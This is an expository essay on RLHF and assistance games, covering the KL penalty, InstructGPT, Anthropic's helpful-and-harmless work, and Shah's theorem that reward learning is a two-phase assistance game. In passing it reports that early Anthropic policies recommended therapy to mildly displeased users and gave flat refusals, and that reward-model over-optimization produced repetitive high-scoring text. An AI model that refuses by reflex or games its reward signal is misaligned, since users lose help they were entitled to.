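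If the policy gives a response a probability of 2% and the reference model gives it 1%, the logarithm is log 2 = 0.69, and at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.069 points. Averaging the logarithm over the policy's responses gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's, so the second term is called the KL penalty.

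Ziegler and colleagues found that a model trained for cheerfulness without the penalty produced strings of repeated words that the reward model scored highly but no reader would call cheerful. The penalty keeps the text coherent, which mattered because the raters had judged only its style. It also keeps the responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on very different text, and Stiennon and colleagues found that pushing the scores too high made summaries worse.

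The policy that maximizes the objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

In other words, it takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose that for "fix my report" the reference model writes a light edit 80% of the time and a rebuild 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the rebuild 1 point higher. The best policy then depends on β:

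| β | Probability of a rebuild |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

A high β leaves the policy nearly unchanged, while a low β makes it almost always produce the highest-scoring response, even when others score only slightly lower. In practice, training only approximates this formula. These projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

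The formula contains no sum over time steps, although a language model writes one token at a time. Stiennon and colleagues treated each token as a step, but their reward model scored only the finished summary, and they set the discount factor γ to 1. The policy also receives no new information from the user between tokens. Choosing tokens one by one is therefore equivalent to choosing the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends.

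This turns a conversation into a one-step problem. The prompt can contain earlier turns, so the policy can learn to take account of what the user has already said. But when the policy answers "fix my report" with a question, no user replies during training. The reward model scores only the question, and the 10 points for delivering the right version afterwards are not counted. Raters may well prefer a good question to a hasty edit, in which case the reward model will score it highly, but that depends on the raters thinking ahead.

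### InstructGPT

Up to this point, each model had learned one task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions on a wide range of tasks. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 by supervised learning, then collected rankings of its outputs to train a reward model, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve the fine-tuned model. Rankings are an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons.

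OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. On its set of prompts, people preferred the outputs of the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful and produced less toxic text.

Much of the gap between the two models probably reflects how badly pretraining alone prepares a model to follow instructions, so the result doesn't mean that the small model contained more knowledge than the large one. The comparison combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much RLHF added. Still, it suggested that a fairly small amount of training after pretraining could matter more to users than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way.

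Reinforcement learning can damage what a model learned in pretraining, so OpenAI mixed some pretraining into the final stage. Ouyang and colleagues reported that models trained this way had only minimal drops in performance on standard language tests.

### Helpful and harmless assistants

Anthropic published its own version shortly afterwards in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It dropped the supervised stage and trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. For one dataset, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and chose the more harmful response, which the reward model learned to score lower.

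Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both largely solved this, but some early policies still recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed how they had collected the data. Because the crowdworkers always steered conversations towards harm, the data had no examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and a flat refusal scored about as well as anything could. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage partly fixed the problem.

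Bai and colleagues used the KL-penalized objective with a coefficient of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, a difference that corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They suspected that they could have left the penalty out.

They relied more on fresh data. In roughly the last five weeks of data collection, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. They called this "iterated online" training, though it was much closer to the batches of 2019 than to the continuous loop of 2017. The reward model stayed fixed while each policy trained, and each round started again with new models.

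To test whether the weekly updates helped, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the earliest model. The other was an even mixture of comparisons from that model, a model that used a reward model to pick the best of several drafts, and the weekly RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This shows that comparisons between better responses are worth more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because two of the three sources in the mixture were better than the earliest model.

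Bai and colleagues also tested whether RLHF weakened a model's other abilities, an effect some researchers called an alignment tax. They gave models of seven sizes standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on every test except one of trivia when the models had no worked examples to follow, and left scores unchanged when they did. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without this kind of training.

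## Why laboratories adopted the pipeline and not assistance games

By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained large language models with RLHF, while assistance games had rarely been used outside small simulated environments. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why researchers had largely dismissed these games for complex settings. The assistant has to plan while uncertain about the reward, which researchers considered intractable, and its designers need a model of how the user will respond to anything it does. These difficulties help explain why assistance games remained limited to small problems. Cheap data, convenient engineering and who worked at the companies also contributed a lot to RLHF's success.

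### The cost of an exact solution

An ordinary MDP can be solved in time that grows only as a power of its size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that hiding part of the state makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The known exact methods for it take exponential time in the worst case.

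Problems with two or more decision-makers who see different things are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that they are NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve them all in polynomial time. Exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For example, if an agent makes one of two observations at each step, after ten steps it could have seen 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. If it has two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign an action to each history. The best assignment for one agent also depends on what the other would do after every history it might have seen.

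A CIRL game has two decision-makers, but θ is the only private information, so the game reduces to a POMDP and avoids this worst class. The hypothetical coordinator must still choose among rules that give the human an action for every θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to avoid this search.

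Malik and colleagues' method relies on an exact planner working backwards from the end of the game. When the planner evaluates a plan for the robot, it already has the robot's reply to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate her best action for each θ and ignore every other rule. In the example, this takes 3 × 10 = 30 evaluations for each world state and robot plan. They proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also works for a noisily rational human, as long as her choices depend only on each action's value to her.

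They tested it on a game in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, finding the robot's best policy took the following times.

| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | Malik and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

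With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to approximate solvers and solved a version with about 10 billion states. But the game still had only a few recipes and at most seven ingredients, and they acknowledged they were far from handling the real world.

These results concern exact solutions, and nobody expects language model training to find those either. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and an intern at Berkeley studied a game in which the human is still finding out what she likes, so the robot needs beliefs about her beliefs. POMDP solvers scaled very badly on such problems. The intern instead used PPO to train a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, with simulated humans. On some of the problems, he then ran a standard solver for hours and confirmed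 that the network had found the best policy.

Those problems were tiny, and PPO later struggled in a much larger game set in Minecraft. Still, the complexity results explain why the theorists' examples were small better than they explain why companies with large computing budgets didn't try an approximation.

### A prior and a model of the user

An assistance game also requires its designers to specify more at the start. They need a probability distribution over θ and a human model that covers the whole interaction.

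In the writing example, the distribution over θ is two numbers, the probabilities of a copy-edit and a rebuild. For a general assistant, θ would have to cover everything that any user might want from any conversation. Nobody has good techniques for keeping an explicit probability distribution over such a large space of rewards, and some researchers who think well of assistance games give this as a reason they don't work on them. RLHF avoids the problem by keeping only the reward function that best fits the comparisons.

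Assistance games also require more of the human model. It has to predict what the user will do next, whatever the assistant has just done, whereas in RLHF it only has to predict which of two finished responses a rater will prefer. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) measured what happens when an AI system trains with a partner unlike the people it will meet.

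At the time, AI systems had beaten human experts at games such as Go by training against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this works less well for cooperation. In the competitive game, the AI system expects its opponent to play perfectly and picks the move that guarantees it 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the system gets 7. In the cooperative game, it expects its partner to play perfectly too and aims for a shared reward of 8. If the partner makes a mistake, they both get 1, the worst possible result.

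Their experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and earn 20 points for serving it. The game isolates the effect of the human model, though it is not a full assistance game because both cooks know the goal. Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

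Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with the stand-in. In one kitchen, such an agent used only the top pot and would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. Agents trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in.

The experimenters then paired the agents with 60 people recruited online. The agent that trained with an imitator earned more than the others in three kitchens and about as much as the best of the others in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues also suspected that poor imitators had made their agent perform worse in two of the kitchens.

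The most worrying result for assistance games came from a planning algorithm, which the researchers could run in only two kitchens. The planner did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in, but it got stuck in loops when it had a model of the other imitator instead, even though both imitators had learned from the same kind of games. A planner that treats its model of the human as exact can therefore fail even when the model is roughly right.

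Later experiments in the same game show that the problem is difficult but that progress is possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that spoils its partner's soup by adding onions, although she wants to cook only tomatoes. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen. One agent, trained to handle several styles of play, scored higher on average with them than an expert human partner did.

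An assistance game can also fail because the user doesn't behave as the game assumes. In one of Malik and colleagues' simulations, with four recipes, a human and a robot cooked the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human chose actions that would teach the robot. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she wasn't. A pilot study suggested that people do teach robots this way, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

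This is good evidence that an assistance game needs a realistic human model, but not that a large company couldn't have built one. The Bradley–Terry formula is also a human model, and often a wrong one, but a developer can use it without first working out how a user behaves in conversation.

### Stored comparisons and live partners

Once a company has collected a comparison, it can check the rater's work, use the comparison to train reward models of different sizes, and combine it with later batches.

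A recorded conversation is much less useful for training in an assistance game. Suppose the assistant in the recording started copy-editing, and the user replied that she wanted the argument rebuilt. If the new policy responds with a question instead of copy-editing, the recording doesn't contain her answer. A person or a simulator has to supply one, and must supply another reply each time the policy departs from the recording.

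The difference in human labour could be very large. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies over 2 million episodes, scored by a reward model that was trained on at most 60,000 human labels. If a person had spent one minute on each episode instead, training one policy would have taken about 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 17 people.

A simulated user would also have saved this labour, but good simulators were hard to make. Even for a kitchen with six possible actions, Carroll and colleagues had to design the inputs to their imitators by hand. The imitators sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. A convincing simulator of a person in an open-ended conversation would itself have to be a good language model, and the companies were only beginning to build those.

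Comparisons go out of date as the policy improves, so Bai and colleagues collected new ones every week. But a weekly batch is much easier to organize than a live partner for every episode.

Language also suits comparisons unusually well, because a rater can read two complete replies and say which is better. Laidlaw and colleagues considered a full RLHF baseline for their Minecraft game and decided that it did not fit. RLHF for language models compares single replies, and the equivalent in Minecraft would be single actions. More than half of these are usually movements, and it is unclear whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Raters could judge longer clips, as they did in 2017, but each clip would also depend on what the human player did. If the first widely used AI assistants had been household robots, RLHF might have suited the data less well.

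The need for data seems to be the strongest technical reason. In practice, it constrained any company that wanted to train an assistant before good user simulators existed, and published figures for RLHF show how much a modest number of comparisons could achieve.

### Parts that work separately

The stages of RLHF can also be useful on their own. Without any reinforcement learning, a company with a reward model can have its language model write 16 versions of a report and show the user the one with the highest score. It can fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses to many prompts, or use the scores to help remove bad examples from other training data.

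OpenAI's products show how a company could adopt human feedback in steps, selling a model that used human ratings before one that had gone through the full pipeline. According to the comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), OpenAI seems to have made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. For the next version, text-davinci-003, it used PPO and a reward model.

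A company halfway through building an assistance game would probably have had less to sell than one halfway through building the pipeline. A distribution over goals and a simulated user are research tools, and neither improves the assistant until someone trains a policy with them.

Faults would also be harder to trace. Suppose an assistant trained this way asks too many questions. Its designers may have made the distribution over θ too broad, set the penalty for asking a question too low, or built a simulated user that answers more patiently than real people. The training algorithm may also have failed to find the best policy. A high average return during training would not rule out the first three faults, since it depends on the same distribution, penalty and simulated user. In RLHF, developers can at least test the reward model on new human comparisons before they train a policy against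 it.

Engineering is one of the few reasons with direct evidence of motive. Ziegler and colleagues recommended separate batches because of bugs and careless raters. However, they were choosing between two ways to organize RLHF, so their experience doesn't show that assistance games can't be divided into parts. For example, the algorithm in *AssistanceZero* learns to predict the user's goal and next action separately from choosing the assistant's action.

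### What pretrained models changed

In the examples from 2016, the robot had almost no information about what the human wanted and had to learn it from her actions. A user of a language model can describe what she wants. The model has also been trained on millions of documents in which people make similar requests and others respond, so it can often infer what she leaves out.

The better the first guess, the less an assistant gains by planning to learn more. In the writing example, the option to ask adds 1.5 points when the assistant is 75% sure what the user wants, 0.5 when it is 85% sure, and nothing above 90%.

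This depends on mistakes doing little harm. Suppose instead that the assistant works for a day without supervision, and that the wrong version loses the user 40 points because she has to undo it. If the assistant is 95% sure, acting immediately is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, compared with 9 for asking first, so it should ask. Acting immediately is better only if it is more than 98% sure. Short chats about low-stakes tasks therefore made the gain from assistance games look smaller than it would be for longer and riskier work. This account of the incentives is a reconstruction, and it is less well documented than the engineering reasons.

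Deep learning also weakened the safety argument for assistance games. In a classical planner, the designer writes down the belief about θ and the rule for updating it, so the machine is uncertain about the reward by construction. Training a neural network selects for good behaviour on the training examples, but the designer does not choose how the network produces that behaviour. One network might keep track of what the user could want, while another might have learned when questions tend to earn a reward. Both could behave identically throughout training and then differ in a new situation.

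Some researchers who consider assistance games a very good framework don't work on them because designers can't choose how a neural network reasons. They would be keener if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. The objection applies equally to RLHF, but RLHF never depended on designers having that control, whereas much of the appeal of assistance games was that the machine would really be uncertain about its goal.

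### People and products

Assistance games and RLHF were also developed in different places. Hadfield-Menell was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley under Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell when Filan interviewed him in 2021. All six people who wrote the 2018 paper on faster solutions were at Berkeley, as were all eight who wrote *AssistanceZero*. Several of the Berkeley researchers were roboticists, which is partly why their papers refer to a "robot" even when they mean any AI system. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game to be small enough for academic groups to train agents in.

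The people developing RLHF worked at companies that were also building large language models. Christiano, who had first written about the idea in 2015, joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using artificial feedback for the first project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. That year, Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT model, helped him try the method on an older kind of language model, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who thought language was the most important area to study, then built the team that completed the 2019 experiments. When the later summarization work seemed ready for commercial use, some of the team's members began applying the method to products under Ryan Lowe.

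Christiano was trying to align AI, not to find the most profitable way to train a chatbot. He thought the simplest plausible approach was for people to evaluate a model's actions, perhaps with AI help, and to train the model on their evaluations. RLHF was the basic version, and he hoped to follow it with methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that much earlier alignment work is necessary only if RLHF needs an impractical amount of human feedback, though he names no examples.

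"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons. This was good evidence against machine-learning researchers who had expected the method to need too much human feedback. Each later project applied it to a larger or more useful model. Assistance games had no comparable series of demonstrations. This probably mattered more than any theoretical comparison of the two approaches, because an engineer at OpenAI in 2020 could copy a working RLHF system from a colleague.

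It is less clear how much commercial success then strengthened RLHF's position. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Christiano attributed its success less to RLHF than to OpenAI's decisions to train it to converse directly with end users and make it much easier to try. He also noted that many of these users hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. A commenter replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that written examples would have given OpenAI much less control over what the model said.

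The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved badly in public, as evidence that supervised training was not good enough for a product, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. The comparison between the two text-davinci models is more direct, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them, including the pretraining data. The available evidence doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano and his critic did agree that the method was useful, and Christiano thought that someone would have developed it sooner or later.

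### Whether anyone chose

There appears to be no published account of a laboratory training a large language model in an assistance game, comparing the result with RLHF and rejecting the assistance game. A laboratory may have done this privately, since companies don't publish everything they try. The closest published example is a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind considered CIRL and objected to its assumptions without testing it.

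When companies needed a way to train their models, RLHF was already working in-house, and nobody had an assistance-game system of similar size to offer them. To say that laboratories "chose" RLHF over assistance games therefore suggests more of a contest than the evidence supports, and RLHF's success is little evidence of how well an assistance game would have worked at the same scale. The intern who had worked on the Berkeley game in 2017 concluded in 2026 that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models. He also thought the theory had not been very fruitful, a harsher judgement than that of researchers who still like the framework but think it suits a different kind of AI. Neither judgement rests on a large-scale trial of assistance games.

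## Is RLHF a degenerate assistance game?

Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a possible instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Rohin Shah and colleagues proved a more general version of this claim in their 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. They showed that learning a reward function and then optimizing a policy for it is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. RLHF works in that order, so it looks like a degenerate assistance game, one that meets the definition but lacks the part that made the definition interesting.

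### The two restrictions

The theorem compares two kinds of problem. In a reward-learning problem, as Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, a system first interacts with a person and forms a guess about her reward function, which can be a probability distribution over reward functions. A planner then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under that distribution, with no way to get more information from her.

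The other kind is an assistance POMDP, in which the human's behaviour is a fixed function of θ. Shah and colleagues restrict it in two ways:

- It is communicative if the human's actions affect neither the state of the world nor the reward. All she can do is give the assistant information.
- It is two-phase if there is a moment before which the assistant only asks questions and after which the human does nothing. The questions leave the world as it was and earn the same reward as doing nothing.

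In the writing example, the problem is communicative if the user answers questions but never edits the document herself. It is also two-phase if the assistant must ask all its questions before its first edit and the user leaves the room when editing starts.

### Why the problems are equivalent

A reward-learning problem in which the system may ask k questions can be turned into an assistance problem. For the first k steps, the assistant asks questions and the human answers them, while the state of the environment stays fixed. For each θ, the answers have the same probabilities as in the original problem. After that, the assistant acts in the original environment and the human stays silent. Any plan for the reward-learning system is then a policy for the assistant. The k-step delay multiplies all the later rewards by the same discount factor, γᵏ, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

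In the other direction, the questions and answers become the reward-learning phase. At the end of it the assistant has a belief b(θ), and from then on it learns nothing more about θ. The human is silent, the assistant cannot see its rewards, and the world responds to its actions in the same way whatever θ is. The expected return of any policy in the acting phase is therefore

Σ b(θ) · E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ]

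where the first sum runs over θ, and R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the belief. We can move the average over θ inside because a given policy produces the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, under every θ.

The acting phase is thus an ordinary MDP with reward R̄. An assistant that is uncertain which of many reward functions is correct, and can never learn more about them, should act exactly as if it were certain that their average is correct.

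### RLHF in these terms

RLHF fits the two-phase problem as follows.

| Two-phase assistance problem | RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden parameters θ | The reward function behind the raters' choices |
| Questions | Pairs of responses to the same prompt |
| Answers | The response the rater prefers |
| Human model | The Bradley–Terry formula |
| Belief after the questions | One fitted reward model |
| Acting phase | Policy training, then use |

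The KL penalty has no counterpart in the left-hand column. An exact solution would always write the response with the highest average reward, whereas the penalized policy may write it only some of the time. In an exact solution, the belief would be less certain on unfamiliar text, which would protect against errors there.

Developers also go back to their raters for new comparisons, as Anthropic did every week. Shah and his colleagues call this interactive reward learning, in which a system might alternate between ten steps of learning the reward and ten steps of acting. Shah told TalkRL that they included it in their paper because people kept suggesting it as a fix, and they wanted to show why it doesn't work. The learning and acting modules still plan separately. Training doesn't reward this week's policy for leaving a choice open until next week's comparisons arrive. Weekly batches therefore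 amount to a series of two-phase problems, which keep the reward model up to date but don't reward the policy for seeking information.

### A best guess and a belief

The theorem allows the planner to receive a distribution over reward functions, but RLHF normally gives it a single fitted reward function. This further simplification can make the results much worse.

Suppose the assistant has to revise the report overnight. There is a 60% chance that the user wrote it for her company's board and a 40% chance that she wrote it for specialists. If the assistant revises it for the wrong readers, the user will spend a morning undoing the changes.

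| Action | Board (60%) | Specialists (40%) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rewrite for the board | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B: rewrite for specialists | −20 | 10 | −8 |
| C: correct the typos only | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An assistant that keeps only the likelier hypothesis chooses A, predicting a reward of 10 but getting −2 on average. An assistant that uses the average reward chooses C and gets 3. A is the right choice only if the probability of the board is above 23/30, or about 77%, so the first assistant chooses wrongly whenever that probability is between 50% and 77%.

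By the theorem, no policy can beat C if the assistant will never learn more, so acting on the mean reward loses nothing in that case. If the assistant could ask who the readers are, it would score 9 after losing 1 point for asking. The best-guess assistant scores 11 points less than that. A better estimate would recover 5 of those points without changing the order of training. Only the other 6 require feedback after the assistant has seen the task, so critics of RLHF who attribute the whole shortfall to the separation of learning from acting overstate its effect.

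Reward learning does not require a planner to act on a single best guess of the reward. Shah noted that many deep-learning versions of IRL assume certainty about the reward, but that they don't have to. A planner could even maximize the worst-case reward, which in this example also leads to C. Where the full Bayesian calculation is intractable, one partial remedy is to average several reward models. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with three models, whose predictions they first put on a common scale. The, result is a crude version of R̄, and because networks trained on overlapping data will share many of their mistakes, it can be wrong even when the three predictions are close together.

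Averaging rewards also requires a common scale, which is hard to get. Dividing all the rewards in the specialists column by ten would not change the ranking of a user who wrote for specialists, who would still prefer B to C and C to A. But it would raise the expected reward of A to 5.2 and lower that of C to 1.9, changing the best action. Comparisons show how strongly people feel only through how consistently they choose, and only if the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes their mistakes.

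It also matters that no information will arrive later. Suppose the assistant can work on the report only once, either tonight or tomorrow, after the user has named her readers. Its belief tonight is as fixed as in RLHF's acting phase, but C earns 3 tonight, whereas waiting earns 10 tomorrow. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses games like this, in which the assistant cannot learn about the reward until a set time and then learns it completely. The solution trades off expected reward against the ability to optimize whichever reward function turns out to be true. Most real assistants do get some information later, since the user reads the result and reacts.

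### Whose answers, and to which questions

In the two-phase problem, the assistant will help the same person who answers the questions. In RLHF, hired raters answer them, developers fit the reward model as if all the raters were one person, and other people use the product.

Roboticists do something similar. Newman's (2024) thesis on robots that assist people describes how researchers ask people which solution they think they would prefer in an abstract situation, then pool several people's answers to train a preference model. Newman objects that these answers may not match what people prefer in the real situation, and that they miss preferences that change while the robot is working. A rater who compares two rewrites of a stranger's report is in much the same position, because she doesn't know the board and won't be at the meeting.

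RLHF developers also choose questions less carefully than the theorem assumes. An optimal assistant would choose each question for its effect on later reward. In the overnight example, finding out who the readers are raises the expected reward from 3 to 10. Finding out whether correcting the typos is worth 2 or 4 adds nothing, because C is the best choice either way. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons on which their reward models' predictions differed, but predictions can differ as much about the typos as about the readers. Later language projects mostly asked raters to compare whatever responses their current models gave to a set of prompts.

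A comparison is also only one kind of evidence. The framework of Jeon and colleagues covers about ten kinds, including physical corrections, spoken instructions, rewards and punishments, and the state people have left a room in. For each, the designer has to specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The instruction "avoid the rug", for example, stands for all the paths that stay off the rug.

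In their example, a robot has to cross a room to reach a goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, her choice can show that she wants the robot to keep off the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal. Demonstrating a good path shows both the goal and her preference about the rug, because she chose that path over every other, including those that end somewhere else. The type of feedback she chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off instead of correcting it or talking to it, that suggests the matter is urgent. A rater who can only pick one of two responses cannot signal urgency this way.

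Comparisons do have the advantage that the designers know exactly which two options the rater saw. For a demonstration, they have to guess what else the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse.

All this evidence could go into the communication phase of a two-phase problem. Using more of it would improve the reward model, but the policy still couldn't learn about θ once it started to act.

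### How a system is trained and what it does

Shah, whose theorem best supports calling RLHF a degenerate assistance game, also raised a serious objection to the label. So far we have compared RLHF's training procedure with the behaviour of an ideal assistant, but he told TalkRL that these are separate matters, because his paper is about what an AI system does, while learning from human feedback is a way to train one. Developers can use human feedback to train a system that acts as an assistance game would recommend, or one that first settles what people want and then pursues it.

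The objection works because there are two unknowns. One is the θ in the table above, the raters' general standard for good responses, and RLHF does fix its estimate of that before training the policy. The other is what a particular user wants in the current conversation. Her words are part of the prompt, so the policy can infer her goal from them, ask about it, and use the answer in its next reply. An assistant in an assistance game bases its actions on the same kind of history.

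Whether RLHF produces such a policy depends on what raters reward. Suppose the assistant is 75% sure that the user wants a copy-edit, as in the first example, and raters score each reply by the expected result of the whole conversation from that point on. The reward model then learns to give the question 9 and an immediate edit 7.5. By a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn is then optimal for the assistance problem. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of their framework that interprets choices this way, as comparisons of the long-run values of actions. One-step training can therefore produce an optimal policy, as long as the raters account for later turns in their scores.

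Human comparisons may not teach a model to ask a clarifying question, even when asking is better on average. Suppose a user types "fix my report", and each rater imagines being that user and chooses, without error, the response she would prefer. All the raters value a clarifying question at 9. Three-quarters of them want a copy-edit and value an immediate edit at 10, while the rest value it at 0. The edit wins 75% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to them will score it above the question, although the question is worth 9 on average and the edit only 7.5. Raters could reach the right answer if they considered everyone who might have typed the request, so the instructions they are given may matter as much here as the structure of the pipeline.

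Shah's paper cannot show how often this goes wrong, because it analyses optimal agents and leaves open how to build them. He still thinks its main point is important: AI systems should combine learning about people with acting for them, rather than first work out human values and then optimize for them. He said he would keep pressing for this, including in projects at DeepMind.

The plan he rejects is more ambitious than RLHF. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls a naive version that people considered before CIRL, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI system to maximize it. "Degenerate assistance game" describes that plan well, because the system would stop learning what people want before it did anything for them. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model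 only has to score replies, and it can give a high score to a reply that asks the user a question.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, not a more general form of it, and emphasize that these games account for interaction and for uncertainty about the user's goal. This contrast is fair as a claim about training, because RLHF's two-phase restriction removes the interaction and its single fitted reward removes the uncertainty. The label "degenerate assistance game" therefore suits the problem that RLHF training sets up. But it describes the finished model poorly, since the model may have learned to ask about the user's goal or to guess it, depending on which the raters preferred.

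## What is lost when learning and acting are separated

A system that must learn what someone wants before acting for her loses nothing if she can tell it everything at the start. Often she can't, because she may be out, the question may not have come up yet, or her wishes may only become clear from what she does once the work is under way. Shah, whose 2020 paper proved that reward learning is equivalent to two-phase assistance, used household examples on TalkRL to explain what an assistant gains in each case by learning and acting under a single plan.

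### A pie for Alice

Alice has asked her robot to bake a pie and gone to the office, where it can't reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot should make it now, ask her which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 10 points, and a wrong one is worth 2. Interrupting Alice with a question when she gets home subtracts 1 point. If the robot does nothing until then, dinner is late, and the delay and the question together subtract 4.

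| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess the filling and bake now | (10 + 2 + 2)/3 | 4.67 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| Make the crust now, ask later, then fill it | 10 − 1 | 9 |

A two-phase learner can only follow the first two plans, either acting on what it knows or putting off all the baking until Alice has answered. The separation lowers its score by 3 points. The best plan has a question between two pieces of baking, and neither module can produce it because the learning module doesn't bake and the acting module can't ask questions.

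Passing the full probability distribution to the acting module doesn't help. Averaged over what Alice might want, each finished pie is worth 4.67 and a crust with no filling is worth nothing, so the module gains nothing by stopping at the crust. Alternating between learning and acting would work only if a baking phase happened to end just before the filling went in.

### What the answer is worth

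The gain from asking is called the value of information. It is the expected reward of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best action without it:

VOI = Σ P(o) · max E[R(a) | o] − max E[R(a)]

The sum runs over the possible answers o, and each maximum is over the available actions a. Once the crust is ready, the robot can expect 4.67 if it guesses and 10 if it knows the filling, so the answer is worth 5.33. The robot should ask whenever the answer is worth more than the reward it gives up to get it, which here is only 1. Even waiting to start, which gives up 4, is better than guessing.

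Leaving aside any penalty for asking, the value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. But a vague answer is worth less than a precise one. If Alice only rules out one of the two wrong fillings, the robot has to choose between the remaining two, with an expected value of 6. Her answer then adds 1.33, barely enough to justify asking.

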